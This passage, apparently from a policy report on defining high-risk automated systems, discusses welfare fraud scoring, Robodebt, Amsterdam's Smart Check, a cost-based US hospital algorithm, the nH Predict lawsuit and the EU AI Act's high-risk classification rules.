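| Money at stake | €6 million recovered | €9.6 million withheld |
| Costs | €1.5 million in staff time | late fees, loans, lost childcare places |
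| Result in the agency's books | gain of €4.5 million | nothing, once it pays the arrears |

If the wrongly flagged claimants lose more than €1,125 each on average, their combined losses exceed the agency's gain, and this would not appear in its accounts.

The agency can reasonably defend the tool. Fraud takes money from taxpayers and can weaken public support for benefits that honest people need. With random checks, the agency would investigate 49 innocent people for each fraudster it caught, compared with four when it uses the tool. This defence is much weaker if payments stop during the investigation.

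It fails if the agency also adopts the Dutch repayment rule. Suppose half of the 4,000 innocent claimants cannot find a receipt and have to repay €6,000 each. The agency then records €18 million in recoveries instead of €6 million, and 3,000 successful investigations out of 5,000, a hit rate of 60%, although the tool correctly flagged only 1,000 people. If the agency trains the model on these results, the 2,000 people with missing receipts will count as confirmed cases and the model will flag more people like them. An institution-centred assessment would show that the tool is profitable and improves every year.

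### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that used income averaging to claim back welfare payments. The Department of Human Services developed it, and the government presented it as a savings measure in the 2015 budget. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the department pursued supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

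Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The department's software took each person's annual pay from tax office records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It then compared the average with what the person had reported while on benefits.

In a hypothetical case, someone is out of work for 13 fortnights, earns nothing and correctly receives a benefit of $550 each fortnight. They then find a job, stop claiming and earn $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000 in the year. For simplicity, this example assumes the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of pay above $100 a fortnight.

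| Per fortnight | Out of work | In work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit received | $550 | $0 |
| Pay after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged pay | $100 | no claim to check |
| Supposed overpayment | $450 | none |

The supposed overpayments add up to $5,850 over the 13 fortnights out of work, even though the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging works for people who earn about the same every fortnight, but people usually go on and off benefits because their earnings change.

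The department could also add a 10% penalty, or $585 in this case. The Royal Commission, in passages that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, points out that a penalty requires proof that the person failed to report a change in income. Officials seem to have assumed that anyone with a debt produced by averaging had failed to report something.

To have the debt cancelled, people had to supply payslips that might be five or more years old, sometimes from employers that had since closed. The department already had the power to ask employers for this information. It saved staff time by leaving this to claimants, and anyone who could not find the payslips, or was too ill or frightened to look, was left with the debt.

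### Ignored legal warnings

The department first described the scheme in an internal minute in June 2014, which did not mention the law as an obstacle. That November, lawyers advised another department, Social Services, that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The government went ahead with the scheme without changing the law.

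The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to the bank regulator APRA's overview of the inquiry, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). During those years a tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Those first-level rulings were not public. By not appealing against them, the department kept the question from the higher tribunal and the courts, and it continued to send the same kind of demand to everyone else.

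In-house lawyers did not stop the scheme either. Neilson (2023) reports in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that in 2017, when the scheme's legality was in question, the legal team at Social Services asked for advice that would justify averaging. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, found the legal teams of both departments "compromised".

Her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and remarks on "how little thought was given to how it would affect welfare recipients". Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Witnesses included mothers of young people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

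The government had raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 430,000 people. It agreed to refund what they had paid and cancel the rest, and a first class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation. Lawyers reopened that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A judge approved the deal in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each.

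The scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to SBS News, so it was a disaster for the institution as well. An institution-centred definition of high risk could have covered it in 2014 if officials had counted the chance of losing in court as a cost. But the government bore that cost only years later, after the first savings had appeared in the budget, and only because claimants, community lawyers and eventually a Royal Commission forced the issue; if fewer people had fought back, the scheme would have looked like a saving for longer.

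A person-centred definition would have covered Robodebt from the start, provided that it included simple software. Such coverage is still uncertain. The EU's AI Act lists systems that help public authorities grant or reclaim benefits as high-risk, but its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Definitions based on catastrophe would have excluded Robodebt because the harm came from hundreds of thousands of separate letters, and no single incident was large enough to qualify.

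### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's officials knew about the childcare scandal when they designed Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. They wanted to avoid the secrecy and bias of earlier systems, according to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*.

City staff already checked applications for mistakes and passed the doubtful ones to an investigator. Smart Check would take over this first screening, according to an analysis of the model by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. A flag would not automatically lead to rejection, but the investigation could be intrusive because it might involve bank statements or a home visit.

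The model calculated a risk score from municipal records such as addresses, household, income, assets and earlier claims, according to Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*. It used 15 inputs and left out nationality, gender and age. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that a caseworker can see what raised the score, whereas officials in the childcare case had seen only the result. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, lists a privacy assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide.

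Developers also tested whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. It did, even without nationality or gender as an input, because the remaining inputs can act as proxies for them. They responded by reweighting the training data, which means giving some past cases more influence and others less. The gaps largely closed in tests, and the city went on to a live pilot in 2023. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post, summarises how the bias changed direction:

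| Stage | Groups the model wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| First version | migrants and men |
| Live pilot, after reweighting | Dutch nationals and women |

One likely reason is that the model was trained on past investigations, which covered only applicants whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. A correction that balanced the errors between groups in the first population could easily unbalance them in the second. Chance may also have played a part, because a short pilot produces few wrong flags for any one group.

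The pilot disappointed the city in other ways too. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reports that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and that it flagged more people, even though one of the project's main aims was to investigate fewer.

Before these results came in, members of the Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients in Amsterdam, had objected that the tool treated people who asked for help as suspects. They feared a repeat of the childcare scandal. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, thought no technical adjustment could remove the threat to recipients' rights, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's republished version of the article. Paul de Koning, who worked on the project for the city, saw the tool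 as a step towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system.

Better test results would not have settled this disagreement. De Koning compared Smart Check with the caseworkers it would assist, whose judgements are harder to inspect. The critics thought the harm began when the city decided to rate applicants by how likely they were to be receiving money they shouldn't. Equal error rates would have spread mistaken investigations more evenly among groups, but they don't measure what an investigation does to a person with no other income. The city could have used the same records to find residents who were entitled to help and had not claimed it, but Smart Check was still meant to protect the city's money.

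A right to appeal might not have persuaded the critics. The Max Planck Society describes research in which benefit recipients were wary of AI in welfare decisions, and a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups while a system is being designed. Amsterdam consulted recipients but went ahead with the pilot over their objections.

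The city had little reason to continue with a model that was neither fairer nor more accurate than its staff. The register lists September 2023 as the end date. Caseworkers continued to screen applications by hand. The city would have to test their decisions for the same group differences to know whether applicants were better off.

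## A US hospital algorithm that measured need by cost

Amsterdam and the Dutch tax authority used risk scores to decide whom to investigate, so claimants were better off with a low score. Many American hospitals use risk scores to decide which patients should get extra help, so a sick patient with a low score misses out on that help. An institution's interests can shape such a score even if nobody intends it, because somebody has to choose what the software predicts. Hospital records don't show how much care each patient needs, but they do show what each patient cost.

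*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in 2019 by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, shows what can happen when a hospital uses cost as a proxy for need. The researchers studied a widely used commercial tool at a large academic hospital, and named neither the hospital nor the manufacturer. Outsiders can rarely examine such a tool in detail, but the researchers had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records.

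### Who got extra help

The hospital ran a "high-risk care management" programme that gave patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Such programmes are expensive, so hospitals try to pick the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, tools for selecting these patients score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

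The sample was 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All were insured under contracts that typically make a hospital bear part of the loss when care costs more than expected. The tool scored each patient every year using data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme. It referred everyone else above the 55th percentile to their doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

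At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients with the same score had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients then made up 46.5% of the automatically selected group, up from 17.7%. No real tool could match this simulation, because it used illnesses that doctors recorded during the year the tool was meant to predict. The study also didn't measure how many people became sicker because the tool didn't select them.

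### Why the tool passed its own test

The tool did what its manufacturer had designed it to do:

1. The manufacturer chose a patient's total medical spending in the coming year as the quantity to predict.
2. The tool learned from past claims which patients would be expensive. Someone who had used little care tended to get a low score, whatever the reason.
3. Anyone checking the tool would compare predicted spending with actual spending, much as a bank compares predicted defaults with repayments. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. On this test the tool was accurate for both groups.
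4. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate prediction of their spending therefore understated how ill they were.

The hospital would not have found the problem by comparing average costs. Its Black patients cost more than its white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker on average. The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when they are compared with white patients who are equally ill.

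Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why less is spent on care for Black patients than for equally sick white patients. Even insured patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off from work or childcare. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have less trust in doctors. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

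Suppose two women are candidates for the programme. Patient A is white, drives to her specialists and can take time off work. Patient B is Black, works for an hourly wage and lives two bus rides from the clinic, so she skips appointments and ends up in the emergency department. The hospital enrols anyone whose predicted spending is at least $28,000.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 5 |
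| Predicted spending | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| Actual spending | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| Part spent on emergencies and hospital stays | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| Enrolled | yes | no |

The tool predicts both women's spending exactly, but it still leaves out the one who is sicker. Classifying it as high-risk might not have helped Patient B. Decisions about health care are a standard example of consequential decisions, so a person-centred rule could well have required the hospital to test the tool for racial bias. But if the testers had compared predicted with actual spending for each race, they would have reported that the tool was fair.

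Predicting cost was a normal choice for the manufacturer. The programme existed partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar tools. But total spending was a questionable measure even for the hospital's finances, because these programmes mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care. In the example, the programme could save at most $6,000 on Patient A and $15,000 on Patient B. A hospital that selected patients by preventable costs might have enrolled Patient B for financial reasons alone.

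### Changing the predicted quantity

The researchers used the hospital's data to build three new tools that differed only in what they predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Predicted quantity | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
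| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients but found fewer of the most expensive patients. The share was still far below the simulated 46.5% because these tools had to predict illness in advance.

Human review did little to correct the original tool. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%.

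The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on national data covering about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then had the tool predict an index that combined health with cost, without changing its inputs or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The test used existing records, so it does not show whether patients became healthier. The researchers continued working with the manufacturer, unpaid, on a version for general use.

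Later researchers have turned the finding into a routine check. They call the problem "label bias", after data scientists' term for the quantity a model learns to predict (no relation to a high-risk label). *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes a question on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested whether a method called AEquity could spot the biased cost measure and help choose a fairer one. The method could do so with records from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. A hospital could therefore run such a check before buying a tool, provided it has recorded patients' race and some measure of their health other than cost.

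### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A tool can also influence when care ends. UnitedHealth, a large US insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded private plans mainly for older people. Some members need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which estimates how much of this care a patient will need.

The families of two deceased members sued in November 2023, according to the trade publication Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions. *UnitedHealthcare must face state law claims in class action suit*, by the law firm AGG, quotes their central accusation, that the insurer used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongly deny care. Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny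 patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reported that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

The court has not decided whether any of this is true. The positions below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

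| Question | Plaintiffs | UnitedHealth | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did nH Predict decide coverage? | Yes, instead of doctors | No, this is a "faulty premise" | Undecided |
| Did the insurer break its contracts? | Yes, it had promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians | Denies liability | Has let the claim proceed |
| Can the plaintiffs sue on behalf of all affected members? | Yes | No | Undecided |

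UnitedHealth admits that Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, went into the hospital in May 2022 and that his records show a fractured leg and ankle. It also admits that someone appealed on his behalf after it denied coverage, and that it did not cover the services he received after the denial. These admissions establish that he went without coverage, but not whether the denial was wrong or what part the software played in it.

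The court cites an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee that found the insurer's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing supports the plaintiffs, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

### What a reversal rate can show

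The most widely repeated figure in the case is the share of denials reversed on appeal. According to Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, the plaintiffs allege that when patients appealed, more than 90% of claim denials and more than 80% of refusals to authorise care in advance were reversed. In September 2026, social media posts presented the 90% figure as breaking news about an AI with a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, pointed out that the story came from the 2023 lawsuit.

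A reversal rate covers only the denials that patients appeal, so it can differ from the error rate across all denials. If an insurer denies 10,000 claims, and patients appeal 200 of those denials and win 180, the reversal rate is 90%. If the appeals were decided correctly, 180 of the appealed denials were wrong, but the 9,800 that nobody appealed could all have been right or all wrong. In general, on the same assumption, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of those appeals, the proportion of all denials that were wrong lies between *a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*).

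| Share of patients who appeal | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 95% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case unchallenged denials would be wrong less than 90% of the time. But the sickest patients, and those with no family to help, may be the least able to appeal even when they are right. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the doctor has sent new documents, which wouldn't prove that the first decision was unreasonable on the evidence available at the time.

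Even a perfect count of wrong denials would measure the insurer's decisions, not the predictions of the nH Predict tool. If staff ignored the tool, its predictions could be accurate while most denials were wrong. To isolate the tool's effect, a researcher would need to compare similar patients whose cases staff handled with and without it.

A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. Independent doctors could review a random sample of 300 of the 9,800 unchallenged denials. If they found that 60 of them, or 20%, were mistaken, the estimate for all 9,800 would be 1,960 mistakes. Adding the 180 successful appeals would bring the total to 2,140, about 21% of all denials. An insurer that looks only at its own accounts has little reason to pay for such a review, since each unchallenged denial appears there as money saved.

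### The case in late 2026

The remaining lawsuit is narrower than the public argument about it. The judge found that federal law overrode several of the plaintiffs' claims, leaving those that the insurer breached its contract and the duty of good faith that goes with it. The main question now is whether the insurer kept its promise about who would make decisions. A patient whom a human doctor wrongly refused could have suffered the same harm and still fall outside that question.

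The plaintiffs also propose to measure the harm partly by how much members overpaid for insurance. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid because they did not get the review they had been promised. On this measure, a member who never needed a nursing home could have the same loss as one who had to leave early. As an alternative, the plaintiffs ask for compensation for the breaches themselves.

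In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's development goals, the savings the company expected from naviHealth and the work of its internal AI Review Board. The board's papers could show whether UnitedHealth judged the tool by its effect on patients or on the company's costs. If nH Predict learned from past stays that insurers had cut short, it could have the same fault as the hospital tool, treating the care people received as the care they needed. The plaintiffs may have trouble finding out whether it does, because the court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's data, rules or source code.

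In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator. The court also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps. Under the earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists a further scheduling order on 18 September, but no ruling on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

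## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The families suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get documents about nH Predict, more than two years after they filed their lawsuit. The EU's AI Act requires some documentation earlier. Before selling an AI system in the EU, a provider must decide whether the system is high-risk and, if so, test and document it. The classification depends on how the system is used, so software that scores borrowers is classified the same way whether a village savings bank or a multinational uses it.

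EU legislators passed the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed interpretation of the "high-risk" label. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft was due by 2 February 2026. The Commission published it on 19 May. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

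### Two routes to the label

Annex I to the Act lists EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to check the product. Software that controls a lift's emergency brake would be a safety component, but software that learns when office workers go to lunch and parks the lift on their floor would not, unless its failure could endanger somebody.

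The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sharpened this distinction because legislators thought the old definition of a safety component might cover too many systems. The new definition covers danger to property as well as to people's health and safety. The omnibus also moved machinery to a separate regime. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

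The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | safety of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies |
| Education | deciding admissions, marking work, detecting cheating |
| Employment | recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers |
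| Essential services | granting public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, sorting emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | assessing the risk of reoffending, judging the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and border control | assessing travellers' risk, helping to examine asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | assisting judges, influencing how people vote |

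A system also has to match one of the uses listed within its area. For example, software that tracks what people say online about a company as an employer relates to employment, but the European Commission puts it outside the list because it does not help to recruit or select anyone.

### Whose harm the list counts

The list protects health, safety and fundamental rights, including privacy and equal treatment. A loss to the organisation using a system does not make the system high-risk.

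The European Commission justifies particular entries by how much people depend on the decision. Recruitment is on the list because it is the main way into the labour market and employers know much more about the job and the process than applicants do. With welfare tools, the Commission is concerned about wrongly refusing people benefits, but also about "singling them out for further inspections". Benefit recipients in Amsterdam objected to Smart Check for much the same reason.

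The Act's list reverses the hypothetical American bank's ranking of its two models. The small-loan model is high-risk in the EU because it scores people. Software that assesses companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets isn't on the list, and the Act's preamble also excludes models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements.

Legislators considered harm when they wrote the list, but a provider classifying a particular system compares its purpose with the list and does not have to estimate how many people it might hurt. The provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk label by claiming that its software is unusually accurate. A damaging tool can fall outside the list. A harmless tool can also match a listed use, though the Act has an exception for such tools.

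### The exception in Article 6(3)

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system does not pose a significant risk of harm, which generally means that it doesn't materially influence a decision. It must meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission illustrates each of them:

| Condition | Would qualify | Would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | sorting school applications by the grade applied for | marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
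| Improving the result of finished human work | flagging contradictions in a completed report | proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | checking whether officials' completed decisions departed from earlier ones | using those patterns to propose a new decision |
| Preparing for an assessment | showing an official which legal provisions apply | recommending how to decide the case |

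Once a system meets a condition, the provider does not have to show separately that the remaining risk is small. The Commission therefore says providers should read the conditions narrowly, because the exception removes safeguards for fundamental rights.

No system that profiles people can use the exception. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health or reliability. Software that scores or ranks individuals will nearly always do this, so this rule may decide more cases than the four conditions do. The rule protects anyone the system evaluates. In one of the Commission's examples, software that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions loses the exception because it also evaluates the recruiters who made them.

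A provider can't avoid the high-risk label just by requiring a human to approve the output, because the European Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that come with the label. But the Commission relies on human review when it exempts some other tools, including software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on health benefits. The official is supposed to check the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If the summary leaves out a diagnosis and the official is too busy to read 60 pages, the applicant could lose the benefit because of a tool without the label. Relying on the official's check seems optimistic, since the doctors who could have corrected the American hospital's cost-based scores did little to change them.

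### One recruitment tool, step by step

A hypothetical software company sells employers a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. It learned what to look for from records of past hires. A retailer uses it to fill ten jobs, for which 400 people apply, and its recruiter reads the 40 CVs at the top of the ranking. The company would classify the tool as follows:

1. **Is it an AI system?** Yes, because it infers from data how to rank people. A program that only rejected applicants without a driving licence would follow a fixed rule, and the Act would not apply.
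2. **Does it have a safety role in a product covered by Annex I?** No.
3. **Does its purpose match a use in Annex III?** Yes. The employment entry includes analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.
4. **Does it meet any of the four conditions?** The company might say that the tool only prepares the ground for the recruiter. But a ranking is an evaluation of each applicant, which is more than a procedural or preparatory task. The tool doesn't improve finished work either, because the recruiter has not read the CVs yet, and it isn't checking past decisions for patterns.
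5. **Does it profile people?** Yes, it uses their personal data to predict how well they would do the job. Even if the company had won the argument at step 4, it could not use the exception.

The tool is therefore high-risk, although the recruiter is free to ignore the ranking. In practice nobody reads the other 360 applications.

The company might respond by selling a simpler product. The European Commission gives examples that show how much it would have to remove:

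| What the software does | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Ranks or scores applicants | high-risk |
| Decides which skills a job needs, then rates CVs against them | high-risk |
| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and skills | exempt |
| Confirms a professional licence in an official register | exempt |
| Puts the facts from CVs into a database that recruiters can search | exempt |
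| Schedules interviews | exempt |
| Helps a candidate adapt a CV to a vacancy | not a listed use |

The database is the hardest of these to keep separate from the original tool. A search that finds 200 CVs has to display them in some order. If the software sorts them by estimated suitability, it is ranking applicants again, and a recruiter may never get to the second page. An alphabetical list would be safer for the company but much less useful to its customers.

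### Who checks an exemption

The company decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must write an assessment explaining the system's purpose, why the use is on the list, which condition exempts the system and why it involves no profiling. It must then register the system in an EU database.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping this registration. The European Parliament and Council kept it in the omnibus, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but companies no longer have to give a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or list the countries where the system is available. A member of the public who looks up the CV database can see which condition the company relied on, but not its reasons. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

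These authorities can also overrule the company by evaluating the system and ordering the company to meet the high-risk requirements. They can impose penalties if the company misclassified the system to get around the rules. This is a stronger check than that available to American bank supervisors under SR 26-2, who do not criticize banks for non-compliance alone. But it depends on somebody noticing the mistake. The company saves money on testing by claiming the exemption, and an authority that reads a one-line entry about a "searchable CV archive" has little reason to suspect that the system ranks people.

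### Disclaimers and AI agents

The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider describes in instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documents. This is difficult to apply to general-purpose chatbots, which can rank CVs even if nobody designed them for recruitment.

A chatbot company's terms of service could ban customers from using the product for hiring. According to the European Commission's draft, the ban would not be enough to keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category if the company's advertising showed a manager asking it to pick the best of five candidates. If a company presents a product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the product's purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. Read literally, this could make many general assistants high-risk,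 so their providers have a strong incentive to exclude such uses clearly in everything they publish.

Suppose the chatbot company clearly specifies that its system must not become a high-risk one, and the retailer ranks its 400 applicants with the chatbot anyway. The retailer has changed the product's purpose, so it takes on the duties of a provider. The chatbot company would normally have to help by sharing documentation and technical access, but Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, exempts it because of that specification. The retailer would then have to document a model it cannot inspect. This is a good reason for the retailer to stop, but if it continues, the applicants have rights against an employer that can't explain how the ranking works.

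A company could divide the ranking of job applicants among several AI agents. One might extract facts from CVs, another look up applicants online, a third write a paragraph about each person and a fourth book interviews for the most promising. Some of these could qualify for an exemption if the company sold them separately. The European Commission would assess them as a single system when their linked actions serve a listed purpose. A calendar tool that is really separate and has no influence on who gets an interview could stay exempt.

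### Fraud tools and fixed rules

The credit-scoring entry has an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A bank's fraud software therefore isn't high-risk, even though wrongly freezing a customer's account for three weeks may leave her unable to pay her rent, just like a claimant whose benefits have stopped. An accounting firm's software for detecting money laundering is also outside the law-enforcement entry, because the European Commission reasons that the firm uses it to meet its own legal obligations and isn't acting for the police. There is some case for treating banks' fraud tools leniently, since customers are often the victims of fraud and blocking a payment quickly can save their money. But this doesn't help customers whose legitimate payments are mistaken for fraud.

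The Commission is stricter about benefit fraud. Its draft classes software that flags benefit applications for an official to investigate as high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. This would cover Smart Check and the Dutch childcare model. But the draft leaves out tax relief, because the Commission does not consider it a benefit or service. A government that lowered parents' tax bills instead of paying part of their childcare costs could apparently use the same scoring model on the same families without it being classed as high-risk.

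The high-risk duties would still not apply to Robodebt because it only followed fixed rules. A welfare agency could avoid them in a similar way by replacing a trained model with a points table that its staff wrote by hand. The table might wrongly flag claimants just as often, but officials and judges could read it, and EU data-protection law would still restrict decisions made entirely by computer.

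### Other gaps in the list

Some entries depend on who runs the software. The European Commission treats a tool that helps a local authority ration home-care hours as high-risk. By the same reasoning, the American cost-predicting tool would probably be high-risk if a public hospital used it to choose patients for extra nursing. The entry covers only public authorities and those working on their behalf, so it would not apply to a private hospital acting for itself, even though a patient who missed out on extra nursing would be equally badly off there. The tool might still be high-risk as a medical device under Annex I.

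The Act does not cover AI systems that governments or their contractors use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If an intelligence service scored residents by their supposed likelihood of becoming extremists, anyone it wrongly flagged would have to rely on national law. The Act would apply if the police used the same software to investigate ordinary crimes.

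Legislators listed insurers' pricing models for life and health cover as high-risk, but not other uses such as pricing car insurance. A night-shift nurse who lives far from a bus route may find a high car premium at least as hard to avoid as a high life insurance premium.

The list also deals poorly with harm spread across a group. Suppose 200 employers in one region use the same CV-ranking tool, which undervalues people who have taken several years off to care for children. Each employer misjudges a few applicants, but a parent returning to work is shut out of most local jobs. The high-risk label requires the provider to look for bias, so the provider could find the pattern, but the classification doesn't depend on how many employers use the tool.

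The list covers wider harm to society mainly through its entry on elections. The software that decides what people see on social media has no entry of its own, but the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks. The AI Act has separate rules for large-scale risks from general-purpose models. It also bans a few practices. Since 2 December 2026, these have included AI systems that make sexualised images of people without their consent.

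### Adding a use under Article 7

The Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law, but only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area would need legislation. These limits remain in the amended Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full with the changes marked.

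Article 7 gives the Commission eleven criteria for judging the risk. Several are about the system: its purpose, how widely people use it, what data it processes, and how far it acts without a human who can override it. Others concern the people at risk:

- whether the use has already caused harm, or serious concern about harm;
- how severe the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group;
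- whether people depend on the result and cannot reasonably opt out;
- whether they are vulnerable or have much less power than the deployer;
- how easily somebody can correct or reverse the result.

Under Article 7, the Commission must also consider the system's benefits and whether existing law already prevents the harm or offers redress. It does not have to consider the deployer's losses from a failure. The Article 7 criteria are closer to a full person-centred definition than the list is, because they directly include power, dependence and reversibility.

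Car insurance, for example, could plausibly belong under essential private services, and many drivers can't opt out of it. But to add it to the list, the Commission would also need evidence that the risk matches that of health insurance, and insurers have no duty under the Act to test an unlisted model for harm. Under Article 7, reports and documented allegations count as evidence, so complaints from drivers could help. But a pricing model that overcharged a million people by €40 each would produce few complaints, because hardly anyone would know.

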